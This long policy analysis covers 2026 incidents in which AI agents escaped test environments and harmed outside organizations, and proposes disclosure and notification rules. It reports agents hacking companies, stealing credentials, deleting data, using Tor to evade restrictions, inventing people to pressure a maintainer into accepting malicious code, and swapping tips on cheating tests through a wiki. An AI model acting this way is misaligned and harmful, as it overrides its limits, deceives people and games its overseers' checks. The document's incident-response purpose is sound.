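Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. In July, it wrote that during the Opus 4.7 runs, the model had extracted credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A victim that believes an intruder only read its data might not think to restore a backup. Anthropic hasn't published its private notice to the affected company, so the company may have known about the deletions earlier.

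The September assessment, published on the 9th, also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search, which relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

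Anthropic says some of the weaknesses in its July account arose because it wanted to disclose quickly. Disclosing quickly was reasonable, since waiting for the September analysis would have left the victims uninformed for another six weeks. However, the first post could have made clearer that the count of three came from an automated search that might have missed others.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

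AISI noticed its incident much sooner. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring picked up data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff stopped the evaluation and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs, across seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions, all between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two.

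Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, although it says some had a limited effect.

Most of the people the agent had contacted had accounts on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. AISI told GitHub before publishing, and they worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had interacted with. This is a good model for other cases, because a platform can reach people whose contact details the operator doesn't have. The maintainer already knew that somebody had submitted malicious code, but could learn from a notice that the people arguing for it didn't exist and which accounts belonged to the agent.

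AISI was slower to inform OpenAI, which says it heard from AISI on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before both organizations published (OpenAI, 2026). Earlier contact might have helped the investigation, because OpenAI's model had reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. A notice to GitHub that named only one model would therefore have been wrong about who used the token.

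AISI's quick detection was partly luck. The agent used Tor to get around GitHub's network restrictions, which set off a general security alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

### Irregular's other clients

Irregular had the same problem with tests for at least three other developers. It told OpenAI on 29 July that a model had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI published this on 4 August, together with the AISI incident, and said the affected third parties had been notified.

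Meta confirmed its case the next day. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters story, the company said its model had exploited a security flaw in a third-party service after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Meta didn't name the service. The news site The Information added, citing unnamed sources, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered the victim's internal environment. Neither account mentions whether anyone had told the victim or when the attack took place.

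On 7 August, the journalist Alexander Martin asked Irregular whether any other clients had experienced the problem. A spokesperson declined to give details because the investigation was ongoing, but said there were "no current open issues" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

There was at least one more client, Google, which confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. The confirmation followed a report in The Wall Street Journal. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped when it identified the companies as real. Google said it had contacted the affected organizations but did not say when.

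Irregular told Sabin that it had informed all relevant labs in late July. By that account, it already knew about Google's case when Martin asked. It may have owed Google confidentiality, but it could have said, without naming anyone, that other clients had the same problem and knew about it. Its statement about "open issues" may have been accurate and still left readers with the wrong impression.

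Google had decided not to disclose the hacks publicly. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt public disclosure was not required. ENIKOS's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says this was because the affected companies suffered no damage.

Google has a reasonable case for not announcing the incident publicly if it told the victims promptly and fully. Anthropic had already made the flaw in Irregular's environment public, so a further announcement would have protected few people. But Google, whose model had done the hacking, made the judgement that there was "no damage", and outsiders had no chance to question it. Anthropic's experience with the deleted records suggests that such judgements deserve some checking. Google's silence also made the problem look smaller than it was to anyone deciding in August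 how closely to supervise these tests.

### How long each step took

The table counts days from when the harm began. It gives a range where only the month, or part of the month, is public. The discovery column shows when the operator or developer learned that its agents had affected an outsider. Irregular first heard of the problem from Anthropic on 27 July, so "late July" means 27 to 31 July.

| Incident (2026) | Harm began | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
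|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (9 days) | 21 July (10 days) |
| Anthropic, first three | April, for the earliest | 24 July (85–114 days) | 27 July (88–117 days), but later for one organization | 30 July (91–120 days) |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August or early September (182–251 days) | By 9 September (at most 251 days) | 9 September (221–251 days) |
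| AISI | 25 July | 28 July (3 days) | By 4 August (at most 10 days) | 4 August (10 days) |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Unknown | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta | Unknown | Late July | Unknown | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July (57–91 days) | By 18 September (at most 140 days) | 18 September (110–140 days) |
| OpenAI, German wiki | June or earlier | Unknown | Unknown | By 7 September (at least 69 days) |

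*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the incidents in Irregular's tests to May, which would fill one of the gaps in Meta's row. But Anthropic's incidents go back to January, so the May date can't be right for every developer.

The last row concerns DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits there over about two months. The agents were swapping tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI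 denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

Most of these organizations published within about a week of discovering an incident. Anthropic took six days for its first three incidents, AISI took seven, and Meta took between five and nine. Google took about seven weeks. But Anthropic's incidents went undiscovered for far longer than it took to publish them after discovery. A rule requiring publication within three days of discovery would have shortened the wait for Anthropic's first victims by three days out of at least 91, while earlier monitoring could have shortened it by months.

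### When only the operator can know

The victims' silence is the most worrying part of the Irregular cases. Anthropic says that neither company knew about the open internet connection until Anthropic's July review. If any victim had traced an attack to Irregular and complained before then, Irregular would have learned about the connection. Models from several developers had therefore been breaking into companies since January without anyone tracing the attacks to the tests.

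Two organizations hadn't noticed the activity, and nothing is public about what the victims of Google's and Meta's models knew. Hugging Face detected its intruder, and DseWiki's moderators started deleting the agents' pages in June, but neither could tell who was responsible.

Nearly every method of attribution that starts with the victim, including fingerprints, log matching and planted text, works only if the victim has noticed something. If it hasn't, the operator has to find the incident in its own records. In the Irregular cases, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, Anthropic then told Irregular, and Irregular told the other developers. Without the first announcement, these break-ins might all have gone undiscovered.

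This is also the best argument for telling other developers about an incident quickly, even if the public announcement has to wait. Irregular worked for all four companies, so it could warn the others once it knew. An operator without a shared contractor would have to contact its competitors directly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside testers on isolation, checks before testing, clear limits for the agent, and live monitoring. It would be useful to also require testers to warn their other clients and agree in advance who will notify any victims.

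### Unnamed victims and withheld transcripts

None of the four developers has named the companies that its models attacked in Irregular's tests. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to identify its victims, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). AISI named GitHub in its public summary, but not the open-source project or its maintainer.

There are good reasons to withhold victims' names and incident transcripts. A named victim may attract other attackers before it has fixed the weakness, and it may lose customers over an attack it did nothing to invite. The security company in the PyPI case would have had particular reason to worry, because its malware scanner had leaked its own credentials. Transcripts are even more sensitive than names, since they may contain working passwords and a complete record of how the model got in. Anthropic said it withheld most of its transcripts to protect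 the affected organizations. It has published one, from the PyPI incident.

Withholding the victim's name makes it harder for people who depend on the victim to find out that they were affected. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data, and those users can't learn about it from Anthropic's posts. They have to rely on the victim to tell them, and the victim may have reasons to stay quiet.

Outsiders also can't count the victims. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a fictional target that shared its name with a real company or website. If Irregular gave all three the same exercise, their models may have attacked the same company. That company would then need all three developers' records to learn which model took what, and if only one developer notified it, it might wrongly assume that no other model was involved. Probably only Irregular knows whether the models attacked the same company.

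A fair default would be for the developer to let the victim decide whether to be named, and to ask again once the victim has fixed the problem. The developer can publish almost everything else immediately, including the dates of each attack, the number of organizations affected, the type of data involved and whether the model changed or deleted anything. Google and Meta published much less than this, though none of these details would have identified anyone.

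### Disclosure as advertising

An announcement that a model has broken into real companies also shows customers that the model is good at hacking. Readers can reasonably suspect that some disclosures serve as marketing, and parts of them do read that way. Anthropic's July post lists differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, and nearly all of them favour Anthropic. One is that its newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. When OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, it mentioned that it was helping Hugging Face use OpenAI's models to improve its defences.

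The suspicion is a weaker explanation for why the companies disclosed at all. Most of the break-ins are poor evidence of advanced skill because they relied on weak passwords, exposed credentials and other basic methods. Google chose not to publish, so it evidently didn't expect good publicity.

Anthropic also took back some of its most flattering claims. Its July view that the models were not mainly at fault was based partly on the models' repeated statements that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it shouldn't have made such strong claims on that basis. It had rerun the newest model from various points in the incident, and the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. A company interested only in marketing would have had little reason to publish that result.

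A victim or an evaluator can check the dates, counts and descriptions of damage in a disclosure. Readers should give much less weight to a developer's early explanation of why the model behaved as it did, especially if the explanation makes the model look good.

### Who can check a developer's account

To check a disclosure properly, a reviewer has to establish whether the developer found every incident and described the damage correctly, and whether the victims received adequate notice. The reviewer can answer most of the first two questions from the transcripts, but the third also requires hearing from the victims.

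Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the attacks, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it, although Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it considers necessary. These terms are considerably better than those of METR's six-day review at OpenAI, which covered only about the week of the breach. The agreement was useful before METR had reached any conclusions, because Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while preparing the transcripts for METR.

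AISI also planned a METR review of its own incident. One non-profit would then be the main outside check on three of the organizations in the table. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the companies for continued access and have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it. He would prefer dozens of investigators from organizations that aren't cultivating a relationship with the company. His concern is reasonable even if METR's staff are scrupulous, because a company can choose not to invite a critical reviewer back.

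Any outside review also needs rules about what the developer may redact. Victims' names and working passwords should be removed from any report, but the date the developer learned of an attack should stay in, even if it is embarrassing. Evaluators could guard against misuse of redactions by stating what kind of information each one removed and whether it affected their conclusions. Delaying publication is easy to justify while the developer is still trying to reach a victim, but much harder afterwards.

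An evaluator who works from the developer's records still sees only the attacker's side. The victim's logs can reveal a deletion that isn't obvious from the transcript, or show that a supposedly stolen password never worked. Developers could include the evaluator's contact details in every notice, so that victims can compare records with someone independent without being publicly identified.

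## Vulnerability disclosure as a model for reporting harm by agents

Software makers usually learn of flaws in their products through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a settled practice in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. There is no equally settled practice for harm by AI agents, and several groups of researchers want AI developers to adopt coordinated disclosure. It suits flaws in AI models fairly well but incidents less well, because the organization reporting an incident is often the one that caused the harm.

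### From a private report to a public number

The practice usually works like this:

1. A finder discovers a flaw, and a reporter tells the vendor (the company or project that makes the software). The finder and the reporter are often the same person.
2. The vendor checks the report, works out which versions have the flaw and writes a fix. Both sides keep the details private in the meantime, so that attackers don't learn about the flaw before users can protect themselves.
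3. A coordinator can step in if the vendor doesn't answer or if several vendors' products share the flaw.
4. The flaw gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE manages. Some vendors can number flaws in their own products.
5. The vendor publishes an advisory with the number, the affected versions and the fix. Deployers, the organizations that run the software, then install the fix.

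CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines these roles in its guide to the practice. Two international standards cover the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the steps between them, investigating and fixing the flaw.

The deadline prevents a vendor from delaying disclosure indefinitely. CERT/CC starts planning publication 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, unless it has agreed on another date with the reporter (*An Overview of the Coordination Process*). Many researchers allow 90 days. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal training data, told OpenAI privately, and published only after the 90 days had passed.

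Finders take a legal risk, because testing someone else's product can break its terms of use or hacking laws. A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its published rules. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes that AI developers make this promise to researchers acting in good faith. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that the proposal would also protect researchers from losing their accounts as punishment. A safe harbour binds only the vendor that makes it, not prosecutors or third parties harmed by the testing.

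### OpenAI's reports to JFrog

OpenAI already had a procedure for reporting flaws in other companies' software when its agents broke into its copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package store. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that AI agents find and flaws that OpenAI discovers while using a product.

| Date (2026) | Event | CVE number |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents use a flaw in how Artifactory renews login tokens to become administrators | Probably CVE-2026-65616 |
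| 6 July | OpenAI reports this flaw, a day after discovering the takeover | |
| 9 July | Agents start using a flaw in how Artifactory stores copies of software images | CVE-2026-66384 |
| 13 July | Agents use a flaw in how it handles packages to run their own code | Probably CVE-2026-65617 |
| 27 July | JFrog publishes 13 flaws, including both probable matches | |
| 12 August | JFrog publishes 25 more, including CVE-2026-66384 | |

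OpenAI's account of the attacks on Artifactory gives a CVE number only for the flaw of 9 July. JFrog's descriptions are the basis for matching the other two flaws to CVE numbers. For example, CVE-2026-65616 lets an ordinary user obtain an administrator's token because Artifactory checks a signature incorrectly. OpenAI says this is what happened on 26 June.

JFrog published the first set of flaws 21 days after OpenAI's report, less than half the time CERT/CC allows. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says the company had already protected its cloud customers and told those who run their own copies to upgrade. The Dutch national cybersecurity centre (NCSC) passed on the news four days later in its advisory *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026).

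The people who found the vulnerabilities also got credit. Willison (2026) counted eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff in the release notes for one version of Artifactory. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* found OpenAI researchers named as reporters in at least three of the public records.

The reports seem to have led to a much wider search for flaws. JFrog listed one new Artifactory flaw in the 23 months before 27 July and 43 in the five weeks starting that day. The list doesn't show how many of the 43 OpenAI reported, but every company that runs Artifactory benefits from the fixes.

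JFrog overstated the speed of the response. It says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, but doesn't specify which event it means. Agents had been using another Artifactory flaw to reach the internet since 26 May, and OpenAI's report mentions no notice to JFrog at that time. They got out again on 8 July through a flaw that nobody had reported yet, which a fully patched system would still have had.

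The agents had found flaws in Hugging Face's software too, and OpenAI could have reported those under the same policy. But Hugging Face also had to find out which credentials the agents held, which private files they had copied and where the copies were. A CVE record has no place for this information. JFrog's advisory for CVE-2026-65616 describes how someone could become an administrator but doesn't mention that agents had already done so.

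OpenAI's report describes no comparable written procedure for telling another company about a break-in. OpenAI now plans to establish who decides on such notices and says it will coordinate them "where appropriate".

### Extending the practice to AI flaws

Most proposals for applying vulnerability disclosure to AI start from the problem that many model failures aren't vulnerabilities in the usual sense. MITRE's definition covers weaknesses that let someone damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hiring model's bias against one group would not meet that definition.

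Cattell and colleagues therefore use the broader term "flaw", for unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. They also point out that models are supposed to make some mistakes. A spam filter that misses one email doesn't have a flaw worth reporting, but a reliable recipe for getting past the filter would be one. Their process has four steps:

1. The developer publishes a model card, a document that describes what the model is for and where it has known problems.
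2. A user submits examples of outputs that contradict the card.
3. The developer accepts the report or rejects it, for instance because the examples are unrepresentative.
4. If the developer rejects it, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data from the developer.

The model card is a poor test of whether an agent caused harm. A break-in is harmful whatever the developer wrote about the model's purpose. The panel is more useful, because an operator shouldn't be the only judge of whether its agent did damage.

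Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for a standard flaw report. The form has fields for the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the recipient set priorities. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and agencies concerned, and eventually to the public. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how the routing could work. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models.

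*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version of the reporting form, designed after a comparison of 12 existing reporting systems. Forms in those systems had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organizations. The new form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could misuse it, then see only the questions that apply.

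The form would partly work for the victim of an agent. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it. A victim like the hinge supplier can't provide any of this information, and victims would often have to answer "unknown". Security researchers who tried early versions of the form complained that "unknown" options were missing, and the designers say they resolved this.

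Adoption of this model has been uneven. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organizations. CERT/CC and MITRE helped design FLARE-AI and have started handling AI-related vulnerabilities in their own work. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays for reports of safety problems that aren't conventional vulnerabilities, including planted text that reliably hijacks a user's agent.

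Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete process for reporting jailbreaks, which are techniques that get around a model's safeguards. Both companies' programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons require researchers to sign secrecy agreements with no end date. Researchers therefore cannot set a deadline for publication, which is what gives vendors a reason to act in vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks has no such agreement and lets researchers tell other developers.

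In all these schemes, an outsider tells the developer about a problem, but after an agent incident, the developer often has to tell outsiders.

### Where the analogy breaks

Vulnerability disclosure depends on five assumptions that people in computer security rarely need to state, and the July 2026 incident tests each of them twice.

| Assumption | Flaws in Artifactory | Harm to Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
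| The finder is not at fault | True as far as JFrog was concerned | False |
| The recipient can fix the problem | True | Half true |
| Delay protects users | True until a fix is ready | False for the victim, sometimes true for the public |
| One flaw has one maker | True | False |
| A shared number lets others track it | True | Only with more information |

A finder who has done nothing wrong gains credit by reporting a serious flaw, but an operator that reports its agent's break-in at a company may be sued. The operator therefore has a reason to report late and describe the damage narrowly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that developers may avoid documenting risks because the record could later help prove negligence.

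Extending the usual safe harbour to operators would be a mistake, because the victim could lose its claim to compensation. A narrower protection would be enough. Courts could refuse to treat the operator's notice as an admission of fault, but still let the victim use the facts in it and the logs behind it. The operator would then lose less by reporting promptly, but could still be held liable for the harm.

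Only JFrog could write a proper fix for Artifactory, but two companies had to make repairs after the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and close the holes in its systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents and search their transcripts for stolen data. A report that only hands the problem to its recipient would leave the other company's repairs undone.

Delay is the most dangerous part of vulnerability disclosure to copy. Keeping a flaw quiet for 45 days is reasonable if attackers probably don't know about it. But whoever has a stolen password can use it on any of those days, so the victim should hear immediately. A public announcement can sometimes wait, for instance while copies of the stolen data are still in an open storage account where readers could find them.

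The assumption of a single maker is wrong for some ordinary software, which is one reason coordinators exist, and it is usually wrong for agents. The break-ins during Irregular's tests involved one contractor, four developers and several outside victims. A coordinator who received all the reports could have noticed the common cause.

A later Artifactory flaw, CVE-2026-82329, which JFrog published on 28 August, shows how useful a shared number can be. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw and that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added it to its list of exploited flaws on 2 September. Anyone who runs Artifactory can compare their version with the advisory and know within minutes whether they need to act.

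A CVE number gives outsiders something to check that an incident number does not. The CVE system also leaves out many of the problems that matter here, because they occur on one company's servers and customers have nothing to install. OpenAI's policy is generally not to reserve CVE numbers for such problems.

A number could still help two organizations refer to the same event, but only if they know it is the same event. In the week of 16 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI would have received two different numbers. A coordinator could have merged the numbers only by comparing indicators of compromise, such as hashes of the stolen credentials.

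### Breach notification and aviation reports

Breach notification deals with fault and delay better than vulnerability disclosure does. When a company loses control of people's personal data, the law in many places requires it to warn them, usually by a deadline and often after telling a regulator. The company must warn them even if the breach was its own fault.

However, breach notification depends on the company knowing whose data it lost. An operator may know only that its agent copied a customer file from a travel agency. The agency knows who the customers are, so the warning has to pass through both organizations, and a slow notice from the operator leaves the customers less time to respond. The usual breach notice also does little to help other companies that the same agent may have attacked, because it describes what happened to people's data and contains few technical details.

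In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can confidentially report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, doesn't see who reported. NASA removes identifying details and warns the industry about the hazards it finds. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though accidents and crimes don't qualify.

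A similar system would have suited the early warnings inside OpenAI. In June, its staff knew that agents were using a package store to get into other systems, and had little reason to think that anyone outside the company had been harmed. A confidential report to a neutral body could have prompted other developers to check their own package stores, and would have given OpenAI less reason to worry about its reputation.

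An outsider harmed by an agent needs to know who ran it, and a confidential report without names can't provide this. Leaving out names would also do little to hide the developer's identity, because the industry has so few leading developers. For example, a report about thousands of agents escaping from a hacking test would point to a handful of companies even if it named none. Confidential reports are a good addition to notices, but they can't replace them.

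### An illustrative notice

The procedure below is an illustration, and no organization has adopted it. Suppose that in the tile importer's case, the agent got the stock clerk's login through a flaw in the importer's web shop software, which hundreds of other shops use. The software company that runs the agent's harness finds the session on Monday morning and fills in a form:

| Field | Sample entry | Borrowed from |
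|---|---|---|
| Incident number | 2026-0417 | Vulnerability disclosure |
| Sender's role | Runs the harness; a client set the task | Vulnerability disclosure |
| Confidence | Session certain; client's intention unknown | AI flaw reports, which allow "unknown" |
| Harm | One price list copied; no sign of changes | Breach notification |
| What to do now | Replace the clerk's password and check Sunday's logins | Breach notification |
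| Indicators | Times, source addresses and a hash of the login | Vulnerability disclosure, adapted |
| State of the agent | Stopped on Monday at 09:20; logs preserved | New |
| Flaw involved | Sent separately to the maker of the shop software | Vulnerability disclosure |
| Others told | Coordinator and model host | AI flaw reports |
| Legal effect | The notice is not an admission of fault | Aviation reporting, in a narrower form |

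The importer receives the whole form. The maker of the shop software gets only a description of the flaw, because it has no need to know whose price list the agent copied. A second table sets the clock:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Start | The software company has reason to believe that its agent harmed an outsider. It stops the agent and preserves the logs |
| Within 24 hours | It sends the importer a first notice, reports the flaw to the maker and copies both to a coordinator |
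| Within 72 hours | It sends a fuller notice covering every session it has found |
| Within 7 days | The coordinator sends the indicators, without names, to other model hosts and developers |
| Within 14 days | The software company publishes a summary that leaves out the importer's name and the details of the flaw |
| Day 46 | The coordinator publishes the flaw if the maker hasn't done so |

The last step gives the maker 45 days, as CERT/CC usually does. The other deadlines are judgements. Twenty-four hours is short, but the first notice only has to contain what the sender already knows. OpenAI reported the first Artifactory flaw in about that time.

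The importer should also be able to file a notice if it notices the copying first. It could mark the model and operator as "unknown", and the coordinator would then compare the indicators in that notice with those in later ones.

Because this clock starts only when harm is discovered, it would have done little about the longest delays of 2026, which came before discovery. It also gives operators a reason not to look for harm.

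The procedure therefore needs a second trigger. When an agent leaves its sandbox without permission, the operator should have 72 hours to search its outgoing traffic for affected outsiders. For OpenAI, the 72 hours would have started around 26 May. The agents reached Hugging Face's site that day through a web cache that logged their activity, so a search would probably have found it. OpenAI could then have warned Hugging Face roughly six weeks before the main intrusion.

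Agents visit websites so often that if operators reported every odd request, recipients would stop reading the notices. A reasonable threshold would require notice when an agent enters a system without permission, uses someone else's credentials, changes or deletes data, or disrupts a service. The hinge agent would meet the last condition. A small operator like the furniture maker wouldn't have the staff to meet a 24-hour deadline, so the company that runs the harness should send the notice for it.

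The coordinator is the weakest part of the design because somebody has to pay for it. CERT/CC already declines some valid reports for lack of time or resources. The first notice should therefore go directly to the victim, and a missing incident number should never delay it.

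## Legal duties to report

None of the main incident-reporting laws in the EU or the United States required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face that its agents had broken in. Laws written for AI require the developer to report to an authority, while older laws on cybersecurity and personal data require the attacked organization to report, and sometimes to warn its own customers.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | To whom | How fast | Who else learns |
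|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Nobody automatically |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | National authority | 15 days at most, less for deaths and infrastructure | Nobody automatically |
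| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The public, through an anonymous yearly summary |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | A state agency | 72 hours in New York | No direct notice to victims |
| GDPR | The organization in charge of the personal data | Breach that puts people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours | The people concerned, if the risk is high |
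| NIS2 | Larger organizations in listed sectors | Significant incident | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Customers, where appropriate |
| US critical-infrastructure rule | Critical-infrastructure companies | Substantial cyber incident | CISA | 72 hours, once a final rule takes effect | Nobody automatically |

AI reporting laws are recent. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

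### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. As quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it requires the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

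The Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for complying with the Act, sets reporting deadlines in days, which the Act itself does not. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the Code's deadlines as five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code also allows two days for disruption to critical infrastructure and ten for a death. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI made that connection on 20 July, so under the five-day deadline it would have had until 25 July.

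It is less clear that the intrusion was a "serious incident" at all. The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The first two don't fit. The third might, if the agents exposed European users' personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The fourth fits only if stolen credentials and compromised servers count as serious harm to property. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Code's five-day deadline suggests that its drafters expected developers to report break-ins, but a voluntary code can't widen the Act's definition.

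### The research exemption

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on models that aren't yet on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the July intrusion therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules.

However, the exemption can't cover the whole intrusion, because one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that Sol was available in Europe and that OpenAI had reporting duties for it. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased prototype did most of the damage and that Sol's share was too small to be serious. But it would be odd to assess Sol's share separately, since agents running on the two models shared stolen credentials and methods.

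The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as something a company does to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside one, so this exclusion may not apply, even though Hugging Face's servers were real.

The Commission also told MLex (2026) that it would assess each incident separately, and that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. One of the Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, gives this interpretation some support. It exempts a developer's internal use of its own model only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

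Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach doesn't give companies enough legal certainty. He wants the Act updated if the exemption turns out to cover models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, argues that the existing text can't create a "regulatory black hole" for such models.

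*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems right, given Sol's involvement. If the prototype had broken in alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger claim to the exemption. The exemption makes sense for experiments that affect nobody outside the laboratory, and lawmakers could limit it to those.

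### What OpenAI reported

According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September), OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office but had not reported its agents' use in May of RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

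News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board. The Next Web, relying on Reuters, says Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that a report had arrived. Euractiv says OpenAI didn't report the incident. Both outlets appear to rely on the same remarks, in which Regnier said incident reports were more than a "tick-box", so one of them has probably misread him.

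If OpenAI did report the wiki, it may have done more than the law required. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds it hard to fit thousands of edits on a dormant website into any of the four kinds of serious harm. The Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard.

Outsiders are also unlikely to learn whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported anything to California. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the state's yearly summaries don't begin until 2027 and leave out companies' names.

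### The Commission's investigation

MLex reports that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by early September. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the AI Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

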